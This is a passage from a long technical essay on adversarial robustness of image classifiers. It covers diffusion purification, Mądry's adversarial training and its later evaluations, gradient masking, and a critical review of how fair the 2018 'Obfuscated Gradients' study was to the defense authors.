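| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.76% with PGD, 42.75% with a variant of it |

On ImageNet, at half the budget, Du's group reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack from a reported 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another. They used only 100 images, so their figures could easily be off by eight or nine points.

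They also attacked a simpler diffusion purifier and an energy-based one. The energy-based purifier comes from *Stochastic Security*, whose first author, Mitch Hill, is also an author of the new attack. This purifier moves an image towards more probable ones in 1,500 small, noisy steps, and ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150. Its accuracy under attack fell from the 54.9% first reported to 6%. The 6% is for a version retrained with a smoother network, which the exact-gradient attack needed. The two versions did about equally well against BPDA, so the original is probably just as weak.

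Comparing BPDA with the best attack on each purifier shows how misleading a slope of 1 can be. Defense-GAN's figures are for MNIST, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 9% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | 55% | 3% |
| Energy-based model | 50% | 6% |
| Simpler diffusion model | 76% | 35% |
| DiffPure | 86% | 42% |

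BPDA exposed weak evaluations in 2018, but it barely works against diffusion models. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that DiffPure is almost unaffected by attacks. A diffusion purifier covers the image in noise and redraws much of it, so the classifier's gradient at the purified image is a poor guide to what the attacker should change in the original.

DiffPure's remaining 42% accuracy may be real robustness, or the search may still be too weak, as it was for Defense-GAN. Robustness is more believable this time because two groups using exact gradients and different settings got similar numbers, and the classifier behind the purifier is an ordinary one that would have almost no accuracy at this budget by itself. But 42% is still only an upper bound, and Du's group measured it on 510 images, which leaves a sampling error of about four points either way. DiffPure's randomness may also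 make it look more robust than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the concern that the randomness masks gradients, and Lucas's group had found DiffPure considerably easier to attack when the noise was fixed. Even if 42% is right, it is no better than the 47% that Mądry's adversarially trained network kept in 2018 at practically the same budget, although DiffPure has 93% accuracy on normal images.

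The question is hard to settle because the tests take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 GPU-hours to train a network to imitate a diffusion purifier for use in BPDA. It later succeeded with gradients through the entire defense, but this took two high-end GPUs two days for 64 images, or about 1.5 GPU-hours per image. It also found that the purifier's varying output sometimes causes mistakes without any attack, which makes results harder to interpret. Testers with limited computing power have to scale back their tests. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion purifier, reports robust accuracy on 512 images and recommends gradients from a shortened version of the purification process. It calls this the most precise approximation available, although *ADBM* had computed the exact gradients two years earlier.

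## Why did adversarial training survive, and how has it held up?

Both papers whose claims withstood the 2018 study rely on adversarial training. Mądry's group developed the stronger method, and later attacks have lowered the accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 network by only about three points. Its MNIST network turned out to mask its gradients, though mainly against kinds of attack that the study did not include.

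### How the training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image in that average with the worst image an attacker could make from it:

min over θ:  E[ max over δ:  L(θ, x + δ, y) ],  with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here E is the average over the images x and their labels y, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image.

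Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so Mądry's group estimated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10 the training loop was:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8 brightness levels.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting images and adjust the weights to lower it.
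4. Make new adversarial examples for the next batch, using the adjusted weights.

Seven steps of 2 levels add up to 14, enough to cross most of the permitted range of 16 levels. The group used only one random start per image because the same image gets a new start the next time it comes up.

Step 3 treats the adversarial images as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at the worst image, with that image held fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. This training has neither, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in practice.

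PGD adversarial training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update requires seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights. It also needs large networks. When Mądry's group trained a very small MNIST network against PGD, it learned only to give every image the same label, although the same network could learn to recognize digits with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the group made a standard network ten times wider, and adversarial training still lowered its accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Training on one-step examples would take less computation, but it gave no robustness to PGD at this perturbation size.

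### Why the gradients stay useful

Adversarial training produces an ordinary network, with no rounding, randomness or long loop between the image and the answer, so an attacker can compute exact gradients by backpropagation. The defender also needs those gradients for step 2. If they were useless, that step would produce images that fool the network hardly more often than random noise does, and the network would learn little about real adversarial examples.

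This argument has a gap, because training only lowers the loss under one particular attack. It can do that by weakening the attack instead of making the network robust, as Tramèr's group had found with one-step attacks. PGD is harder to weaken this way, but only experiments can show whether training has done so.

Mądry's group therefore took several test images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. An image with much higher loss could still exist in the permitted range, but gradient attacks would be unlikely to find it.

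Athalye and colleagues wrote that Mądry's group had also run every test on their list of symptoms of gradient masking. The CIFAR-10 results have the order one would expect from a network with useful gradients:

| Attack at a budget of 8 levels | Gradients from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
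| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same network with ordinary training | 86.0% |

More steps do more damage, and the network's own gradients work better than a copy's. Thermometer encoding had failed the second of these checks.

The study's attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, no lower than Mądry's group had already reported. The defense survived because the group's claim was accurate. The claim was also modest, since the group conceded that attacks would succeed on more than half of the test images. In their ICML slides, Athalye and colleagues listed the network as a challenge for others and wrote that they had not been able to break it at all.

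### Cascade adversarial training

The other surviving claim was much weaker. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, wanted robustness to attacks with many steps without running such an attack in every round of training. They had noticed that adversarial examples made in several steps transfer well between networks trained in the same way. One adversarially trained network was 55.8% accurate on examples made from an ordinary network, but 28.5% accurate on examples made from another adversarially trained network.

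They therefore trained one network on one-step adversarial examples, attacked it with several steps, and saved the resulting images. A second network then learned from three kinds of images: normal ones, the saved ones, and new one-step examples made against itself. They also added a penalty to the loss,

λ₂ · Σ ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖²

where E(x) is the network's internal description of an image just before its final step. The penalty pushes the network to describe an image and its adversarial version in the same way.

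The main difference from Mądry's method is that the strong adversarial examples never adapt to the network being trained. They expose the weaknesses of the first network, and the second can learn to handle them while developing weaknesses of its own. Only the one-step attack searches for those new weaknesses, and it is poor at finding them.

Na and colleagues tested the result with a weak attack and a strong one. At a budget of 4 levels, or about 0.016, their own five-step attack left 42.5% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they ran on only 100 images, left 15 correctly classified. A variant that used examples from ordinary networks instead of the saved ones got 16 correct, a difference too small to be meaningful with 100 images. These two results probably explain the study's two different figures. Mądry's method kept over 70% accuracy at about the same budget.

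If Na's group had published only the 42.5%, the study would probably have counted an eighth broken claim. But the group also reported the low number, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it further. Cascade training still improved on the one-step training it started from, which left 4 of 100 images correctly classified under attack.

Accounts of the study differ on whether one defense survived or two, because two papers made claims that held up but only Mądry's offered much robustness. For example, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites the study and names Mądry's defense as the only notable exception.

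### Later attacks on the CIFAR-10 network

Mądry's group published its network's weights, so other researchers could attack the original without rebuilding it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on it and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. They list 47.04% as the accuracy reported before their test.

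| Attack | Accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 44.75% |
| The same with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | 44.28% |
| A search for the smallest change that works | 44.75% |
| Random search using only the network's scores | 53.10% |
| Best of the four on each image | 44.04% |

Three quite different gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and the one that uses no gradients does much worse. Both results suggest that the gradients are sound. The 20-step attack in the original paper had already lowered accuracy to 45.8%. However, the published network seems to come from a slightly different training run, since its accuracy on normal images is 87.14% instead of 87.3%.

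In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, still listed 44.04% as the best known robust accuracy for this network. That bound had not changed in six years, even though anyone can download the network and attack it.

Other defenses with "adversarial training" in their names did not do as well. Croce and Hein tested a network trained with bilateral adversarial training and found 29.35%, where its developers had reported 58.6%. Training with "feature scattering" fell from 60.6% to 36.64%, and adversarial interpolation training fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. All three had seemed much more robust than Mądry's network but were less robust in these tests. These methods change how the training examples are made, and apparently lose some of the robustness that comes from searching directly for the highest loss. Even TRADES, a widely used variant that balances accuracy on normal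 images against robustness, can mask gradients under some settings, according to the review *Auto-ART* (2026).

### The MNIST network

Mądry's group also trained a network on MNIST, allowing much larger changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The group reported 89.3% accuracy under its strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. Athalye and colleagues tested only the CIFAR-10 version.

The network has held up very well against the l-infinity attacks it was trained to resist. Mądry's group ran a public contest to attack it, and Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* preserves the results. When the contest began in November 2017, the best white-box attack left the network with 89.62% accuracy. Twelve later entries lowered this to 88.00% by August 2021, and the contest closed the next year.

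Even the adversarially trained MNIST network showed a hint of gradient masking. In Croce and Hein's tests, a random search that ignores gradients lowered its accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack lowered it only to 90.57%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the random search had been the weakest attack by more than eight points. Gradient attacks on the MNIST network also depended more on the choice of starting point. With 100 steps, PGD lowered accuracy to 92.52% from one starting point and to 89.62% from 50.

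The masking is much worse under other distance measures. Mądry's group had reported that the network also resisted large l2 changes, with quite good accuracy even at a total distance of 4.5. Schott and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defense, checked this with a wider range of attacks. One of them, the Boundary Attack, uses only the label the network returns. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping it wrong. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the results were:

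| Attack | Mądry's network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with many steps | 88% | 13% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 18% |
| Boundary Attack | 37% | 21% |
| Best of all attacks on each image | 35% | 8% |

The gradient attack beat the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network, as expected, but did far worse than the Boundary Attack on Mądry's network, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. The median distance needed to fool Mądry's was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary one, so most of the apparent l2 robustness of Mądry's network was not real.

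Schott's group also counted how many pixels an attacker must change to fool each network if each pixel may change by any amount. Adversarial training had made the network more vulnerable to this kind of change. The median was 4 pixels for Mądry's network and 9 for the ordinary one. With 12 pixels, the attacks fooled Mądry's network on every image and the ordinary one on 81%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the cause by looking at what such a network learns. They trained one by Mądry's method, and its first layer contained threshold filters of the form

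z = max(0, α · (x − 0.3))

where x is a pixel value and α a positive number. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An l-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, and the filter's output stays at zero. This is real robustness to that attacker, and an easy way to get it on images that are nearly all black and white.

An l2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. With a budget of 1.5, for example, the attacker can raise three black pixels to 0.8, a total distance of about 1.39, and all three get past the filter. But the filter's slope is zero below 0.3, so a gradient attack that starts at a black pixel gets no information about the effect of a larger increase. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so it isn't affected.

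Tramèr and Boneh tried the obvious remedy, training on l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks at once. The l1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The network learned the same thresholds, which protected it from l-infinity attacks and hid the gradients from the other two. It seemed robust to all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also describes masked gradients in MNIST networks trained this way.

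Training on strong, many-step attacks can therefore produce gradient masking, as training on one-step attacks can. Researchers had thought that a strong enough attack would prevent this. The tests described above show no sign of gradient masking on CIFAR-10, perhaps because color photographs have few pixels at exactly 0 and thresholding each pixel would destroy most of the picture.

### Other distance measures and ImageNet

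Athalye and colleagues noted two caveats about Mądry's method. Training only on l-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures, and earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet scale.

The first caveat applies to CIFAR-10 too, even without masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks. Accuracy was 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity and an l1 attack for each image, and 8.7% when the choice was between an l-infinity attack and a small rotation and shift. Training on both attacks in each pair raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. An attacker who combined a weaker l-infinity change with a smaller rotation then reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%.

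Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict is unavoidable in an invented problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong clue, a number that usually equals the label, and many weak clues, which are noisy numbers that lean very slightly towards it. An l-infinity attacker can shift every weak clue enough to reverse its lean, but can hardly change the strong clue. An l1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong clue, but has far too little to reverse all the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists only the l-infinity attacker, and one that relies on the weak clues resists only the l1 attacker. For suitable budgets, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, the same as guessing. Real images are more complicated, so the proof does not show how severe the conflict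 has to be for them.

The problem remains open. MultiRobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, including changes of color, elastic distortions and changes to the way JPEG compression stores the image. *Auto-ART* summarizes the results for 16 models as worse than random guessing in the worst case. The worst case is a severe test because it includes the strongest setting of every attack, but a real attacker has no reason to keep to one distance measure.

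The ImageNet caveat no longer fully applies. An adversarially trained ImageNet network was public by 2019. Using 1,000 images, Croce and Hein measured its accuracy at 63.4% on normal images and 27.6% under attack, while its developers had reported 33.38% under attack. Training at this scale is now common enough that *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary models, has a separate ImageNet category. But results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not comparable, because the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

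### The best accuracy so far

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network published in 2024 that classifies 93.68% of normal images correctly. The leading entries still use adversarial training or build on networks trained that way, and most of the improvement since 2018 has come with more training images and larger networks.

| Entry on RobustBench | Added training images | Network | Normal images | Under attack |
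|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best without added images, 2024 | None | WideResNet-34-20 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Best with 1 million synthetic images, 2021 | 1 million | WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |
| Best with 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 50 million | A variant of WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best overall, 2024 | 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

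CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the best network was trained on 6,000 synthetic images for every real one. The quality of the image generator that produces them seems to matter as much as the number of images. With the same type of network, 100 million images from an older generator gave 63.38% in 2021, while 20 million from a newer one gave 67.31% in 2023. Other changes to the training may account for part of that difference.

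Better training methods have also helped. Another entry uses the same type of network as Mądry's, with no added images, and reaches 58.04%, 14 points higher.

RobustBench does not list how much computation the defenses require, but the network names allow a rough estimate. The first number in a name is the depth and the second is the width. The number of weights grows with the depth and with the square of the width, so the best network has between seven and eight times as many weights as Mądry's. Each training step takes correspondingly more computation, before counting the repeated gradient computations that adversarial training needs. The gains are also shrinking. Going from 50 million synthetic images to 300 million, and to a larger network, added less than three points, and no higher figure appeared on the leaderboard in the following two years.

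An attacker can still fool the best network on about a fifth of the images it normally gets right, compared with about half for Mądry's network. Robust networks also remain less accurate on ordinary images, though the gap has shrunk. *VanillaBench* uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.44% accuracy as its reference, nearly six points above the best robust network. It also compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same design and still finds a substantial loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it finds much slower progress.

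The 73.71% comes from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks. An attack designed for this network might lower it. The second-place entry scored 75.28% on the same test, but fell to 73.10% when its evaluators used BPDA to get around a step its developers had added to a trained network.

Proven accuracy is far below these figures on CIFAR-10. One certified network on the leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at this budget, and it classifies only 44.73% of normal images correctly. Proven accuracy is much higher on MNIST, where Croce and Hein found that the most robust network was a certified one, with 93.96% accuracy under attack and a proven minimum of 93.32%. That minimum is higher than the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network under attack at the same budget of 0.3.

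## Were the study's headline claims fair to the defense authors?

In the final version of their paper, Athalye's group claimed that seven of nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and that they had broken six of these completely and one partly under the threat model each defense paper had considered. The counts are correct, but the claim about threat models is wrong for one paper. The group also did not mention in this summary that they had not tested most of the papers' strongest systems. The first version claimed more, and some of it was false.

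### How the headline changed

| Version | Defenses covered | Relying on obfuscated gradients | Broken | Accuracy left to Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2018 | "All defenses accepted" | 7 of 8 | All 7 | 0% |
| 15 February 2018 | White-box defenses without a proof | 7 of 8 | 6 completely, 1 partly | 55% |
| June 2018 | White-box defenses without a proof | 7 of 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | 55% |

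Athalye's group retreated substantially on Defense-GAN. Within two weeks, they went from reporting that it was useless to reporting that it classified more than half of the attacked images correctly. The final paper explains at length why the first attack fails on the real system but doesn't mention that an earlier version had counted the defense as fully broken. Jalal's group did break Defense-GAN the following year, so the original claim that all seven defenses could be broken was true, but Athalye's group didn't have the evidence for it in February 2018. They also revised their figure for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training in the defender's favor, from 20% to 30%.

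Narrowing the scope corrected a false statement without changing any test result. The first version claimed to cover all the accepted defenses but left out at least four. Since it also reported that seven of eight had failed, readers would have concluded that only one accepted defense survived. The researchers with the best grounds for complaint were therefore those whose work the group had never attacked, such as the developers of the two certified defenses. The final paper thanks one of those developers, Aditi Raghunathan, for her comments on an early draft.

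The June version added a defense from Na's group, cascade adversarial training, which became the second on the list to survive, although it claimed only 16% accuracy. Its addition lowered the share of failures from 88% to 78% without changing the result for any other defense.

WIRED still reported seven broken papers in March, although the study had listed six as fully broken and one as partially broken since mid-February.

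### How much the count depends on what is included

Two of the seven broken defenses are open to dispute as entries on the list. Ma's group said that its detector was not meant as a defense, and Ma and colleagues do present the work in their abstract as a way to understand the regions where adversarial examples lie. Guo's group never tested its image transformations against an attacker who knew about them. Removing these papers makes little difference to the overall picture, while counting every accepted defense makes more:

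| Way of counting | Broken at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As in the final version | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Without Ma's detector | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Without Guo's transformations | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Without either | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| All accepted defenses, by the final version's count | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| All accepted defenses, by the count in the conference slides | 7 of 13 | 54% |

The last two rows count every defense the group didn't attack as a success. This is generous to the defense by Tramèr's group, which claimed no white-box robustness. Even so, more than half of the accepted defenses failed. The 2020 erratum on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) doesn't change these numbers, because the correct version of the defense also failed.

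### Was this only gradient masking under a new name?

Most of the study's ideas and methods already existed. Papernot and McDaniel's group had named gradient masking and warned against relying on it. Averaging gradients over random draws came from Athalye's own work on physical objects. The simplest form of BPDA treats the slope of a difficult step as 1. This is known as the straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues had discussed in 2013 as a way to train networks whose units switch on and off at random. It would be reasonable to conclude that Athalye and his coauthors had renamed an old problem and taken credit for finding it.

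Athalye and colleagues answered this objection in the slides for their ICML talk, saying that if this were just gradient masking, they wouldn't have seen seven of nine ICLR defenses relying on it. They seem to mean that researchers already knew to avoid gradient masking, so a mistake this common must have been something else. That isn't convincing, because researchers often repeat known mistakes. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2017 when they broke ten detection methods, after defensive distillation had already failed.

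The paper's abstract calls obfuscated gradients "a kind of gradient masking", so the group didn't claim to have found a separate phenomenon. It contributed a way to sort cases by cause and a method of attack for each. Defense authors needed this more than another warning, because they could know about gradient masking without knowing how to test for it properly. Buckman's group, for example, knew that thermometer encoding blocked ordinary gradients and built a special attack to get around the problem, but that attack was too weak.

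This objection is about who deserves credit. It doesn't help the defense authors, because if the problem was already well known, they had less excuse for missing it.

The diagnosis is harder to defend for Ma's detector. Misleading gradients explain why Ma's own adaptive attack failed, and so why the detector looked robust, but they don't explain why it missed high-confidence adversarial examples. The abstract also inaccurately credits the group's "new attacks" with breaking all seven defenses, since the attack that broke this one came from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work. The study's appendix is unclear about the cause. It first describes the nearest-neighbor search as non-differentiable, which would make gradient attacks ineffective, but later says the whole LID computation is differentiable and its gradient points the wrong way.

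### Breaking the parts separately

Some of the papers combined several defenses, most obviously Guo's, which offered five transformations and tried them in various combinations. Athalye's group broke the transformations one at a time, which doesn't prove that a combination would fail. An invented example with two classifiers and a single pixel shows why. The attacker may change the pixel by up to three brightness levels, and the correct label is "cat".

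| Change to the pixel | Classifier A | Classifier B | System that answers only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels darker | dog | cat | no answer |
| None | cat | cat | cat |
| 3 levels brighter | cat | dog | no answer |

An attacker can fool each classifier on its own. If these are the only kinds of change that fool them, the attacker can never make the combined system answer "dog" but can easily stop it from answering.

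Athalye and colleagues conceded in their slides that they had broken the parts separately. They replied that combining several weak defenses usually doesn't work unless there is an argument that the parts cover each other's weaknesses, as the two classifiers above do. They relied on a 2017 paper by Warren He, Carlini and others, *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. That group attacked two combinations whose components were designed to work together and a third made of three unrelated detectors. An attacker who took the whole combination into account could fool each combination with small changes to the input.

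Three combinations are not many, and none of them was Guo's. The more direct reason to expect Guo's combinations to fail is that an attacker can target the parts together, by running an image through both cropping and quilting, computing the classifier's gradient on the result, and averaging over the random choices in both. This attack treats the slope of the transformations as 1, which may become less accurate as more transformations are added. That happened with BaRT, which looked more robust against this kind of attack than against one using exact gradients. A combination of Guo's transformations might therefore have kept some accuracy against the 2018 attack, although a better attack would probably have lowered it.

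Guo's group hadn't shown that its transformations compensated for each other's weaknesses against an attacker who knew about them, so it was fair of Athalye's group to put the burden of proof on the defenders. But Athalye's group could easily have said in the abstract that the results were for individual transformations.

### The missing tests with adversarial training

This is the most serious general objection, because four of the seven broken papers (Buckman's, Guo's, Xie's and Song's) got their best results by adding some form of adversarial training to the new idea. Athalye and colleagues replied in their slides that the combination was sometimes worse than adversarial training alone.

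| Paper | Best system in the paper | What the study tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Encoding with adversarial training | The same combination | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Purification with training on one-step examples | Purification with Mądry's stronger network | No gain over that network alone |
| Guo and colleagues | Transformations with an adversarially trained network | Transformations with an ordinary network | 0% |
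| Xie and colleagues | Random resizing with ensemble adversarial training | Random resizing with an ordinary network | 0% |

So the group tested only one of the four systems as its developers had proposed it, and that one kept 30% accuracy, whereas a complete break in the slides' sense means accuracy of about 0%. By the standard that made Defense-GAN a partial break, the group completely broke the encoding but only partly broke the best system built on it.

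Still, there is a good argument for testing each new idea by itself. Adversarial training provides robustness on its own, so when a combined defense withstands an attack, the new part may have contributed nothing. Adding thermometer encoding or PixelDefend to adversarial training did not improve on adversarial training alone. Buckman and his co-authors also described the encoding in their abstract as a simple modification that significantly increases a network's robustness, and a reader would take that to mean it helps even without adversarial training.

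The case against Guo's and Xie's systems rests on inference. Both groups used networks from Tramèr's group, which had claimed robustness only against black-box attacks. In Guo's own tests, a network of that kind failed almost completely without a transformation. An attacker who can get through the transformation will probably succeed against a network that weak, but Athalye's group didn't run that attack. A reader who sees 0% next to Xie's name could easily take it for a result about the system that came second in the NIPS competition.

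The choice of datasets left other claims untested. Buckman and his co-authors reported gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and SVHN (photographed house numbers), but the study attacked only the CIFAR-10 version. The encoding works the same way on all four, so there is little reason to think it would resist attacks better on the other three. The claimed improvement on MNIST was only 1.1 points.

### Whose threat model?

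Athalye's group wrote that it had studied every paper under the threat model its authors had defined, and that anyone who tests a defense under a different threat model should say so, to make it clear that the original claims still stand. This practice protects defense authors, because a defense against a weak attacker can be useful even if a stronger attacker can break it.

The group followed this rule for most of the seven papers. All except Guo's reported attacks by someone who knew about the defense, even if these attacks were poor. The new attack on Defense-GAN was more tightly restricted than the old one, which had no limit on distance.

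Guo's paper is the exception, because its attacker never knew which transformation the defender was using. By its own rule, Athalye's group should have labelled its attack as a test under a different threat model. It had noticed how easily such confusion arises, and complained that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different things. To avoid this, it proposed listing exactly what the attacker knows:

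- the network's design and its weights
- how it was trained, and on what data
- the random values used at test time, or only their distribution
- whether the attacker can send images to the model and, if so, whether it returns scores or only a label

A list like this for each of the nine papers would have exposed the mismatch with Guo's paper. It would have needed one more entry, for whether the attacker knows there is a transformation in front of the network.

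The group could still defend the test as an answer to the broader claim in Guo's paper about attackers who know the transformation, but the test did not refute the gray-box measurements.

Some claims were also explicitly about the attacks known at the time. Buckman and his co-authors reported higher accuracy under the "strongest known white-box attack". Taken literally, this was a claim about late 2017, so an attack invented in 2018 can't make it false. Athalye's group rejected this way of measuring success, arguing that a strong defense has to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones, because a real attacker can invent a new one.

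That is a sensible standard for security, and it was reasonable to apply it to papers that had also made general claims of robustness. But it means that "broken" can describe either a paper that drew too broad a conclusion from correctly reported measurements or one with bad measurements that a careful tester would have caught at the time. Thermometer encoding had both problems, and its developers' own black-box test had already shown that their white-box attack was too weak.

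Athalye and colleagues said in their slides that the defense authors had made a serious effort at evaluation and that most of the papers had spent about half their length on it. They blamed the failures on the kind of test used, not on carelessness. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of images is normal in machine learning, but a defense has to face an attacker who adapts to it. They also quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can design an algorithm that they can't break themselves.

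### How the defense authors responded

The best-known public reactions are in WIRED's March 2018 article. Bo Li, a co-author of the paper on Ma's detector, accepted the result as useful. Zachary Lipton, a co-author of the SAP paper, found it plausible. Yang Song, PixelDefend's first author, declined to comment, as did Google, where Buckman and his colleagues had developed thermometer encoding.

None of this is a rebuttal, but it isn't much of an endorsement either, because declining to comment is not agreement. Lipton's response turned out to be right, although nobody had a valid attack on his group's defense until the 2020 erratum.

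Google's silence didn't reflect any lasting hostility to the study. Carlini had joined Google Brain, the company's AI research group, by the time of the ICML talk in July. Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop thermometer encoding, also published a warning about gradient masking in 2018, though it wasn't about his own defense.

More of the discussion took place in private. The study's acknowledgments thank six researchers for discussing their defenses: Li and Ma, Laurens van der Maaten from Guo's group, Aurko Roy from Buckman's, Song, and Xie. This shows only that the two sides were in contact, since a researcher can discuss a defense without accepting the attack on it. The acknowledgments don't name anyone from Samangouei's group or Dhillon's, and the study's two most serious errors concerned those groups' defenses.

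The acknowledgments also thank Aleksander Mądry, who like Athalye was at MIT, for comments on an early draft. Favoritism is an unlikely explanation for why his group's defense came out best, because researchers with no part in the study have since barely lowered the accuracy of his CIFAR-10 network.

Athalye and colleagues don't say in their slides whether they showed the defense authors their results before the first version went online. Sharing the attacked images in advance would have been a stronger safeguard. Samangouei's group could have run them through the real Defense-GAN and seen that it labelled many of them correctly, and Dhillon's group could have done the same with SAP. In a similar exercise in 2020, Carlini's group contacted every defense's authors before submitting its paper and offered to share code or adversarial examples.

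The fullest public response from a defense author came the same year, when Guneet Dhillon, first author of the SAP paper, worked with Carlini on the erratum.

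## Did reviewing and testing of defenses change afterwards?

Testing changed a good deal within about two years. By 2020, most new defense papers included an attack designed specifically against the defense, and anyone could run a standard set of strong attacks without tuning them. There is much less evidence that reviewing changed, and leading conferences kept accepting defenses that didn't work.

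### What the study recommended

Athalye and colleagues ended their paper with three recommendations: define a realistic threat model, make specific claims that others can test, and attempt an adaptive attack. They acknowledged that earlier papers had made many of these points.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" argues that a realistic attacker knows at least the network's architecture and how the defender trained it, and can send it images. Its example of a testable claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each image by at most 0.031 in l-infinity distance. Others can check such a claim only if they have all the details of the defense, preferably with a trained model and the code, which only four of the nine groups had released in full.

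The third recommendation also covers defenses that change during testing. If researchers attack their defense and repair a weakness they find, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and they need a new one aimed at the repaired version. Athalye and colleagues compared the final attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers should use only after they stop adjusting the model.

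In a May 2018 page of advice based on the group's second ICML talk, Carlini used a toy cipher to explain why existing attacks aren't enough to test a defense. The cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker breaks it by moving them back 13. Switching to 14 places defeats that attack but makes the cipher no more secure. He also gave specific numbers for running attacks, such as at least 1,000 gradient steps from at least ten random starting points.

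The RobustML list was meant to keep claims testable after publication by showing each defense's claimed accuracy and threat model next to any outside attacks on it. But it relies on outsiders to run the attacks and submit results, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted in *RobustBench* that they didn't do so often enough to keep the list up to date.

### The 2019 guidelines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a much longer document, soon replaced Carlini's page. It set out principles and a checklist for testing defenses, and was addressed to reviewers as well as researchers. Its nine authors included Mądry, as well as Papernot and Goodfellow, whose own defenses had failed. Papernot had developed defensive distillation, and Goodfellow had worked on thermometer encoding.

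Much of the document expands on the study's three recommendations, but some of its rules are stricter. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, except as a bare minimum. By that rule, the experiments in Guo's paper on image transformations would hardly count as an evaluation. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by sending images to the model. Under the rules for attackers, an attack outside a defense's stated threat model can be useful research, but it doesn't break the defense.

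They also explained why releasing code matters. For the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses had taken five times as long as testing them. A short conference paper can't specify every detail of a defense, so the code is the definitive description. Rebuilding a defense without its code can also introduce errors, as happened with stochastic activation pruning (SAP), where the error came to light the following year.

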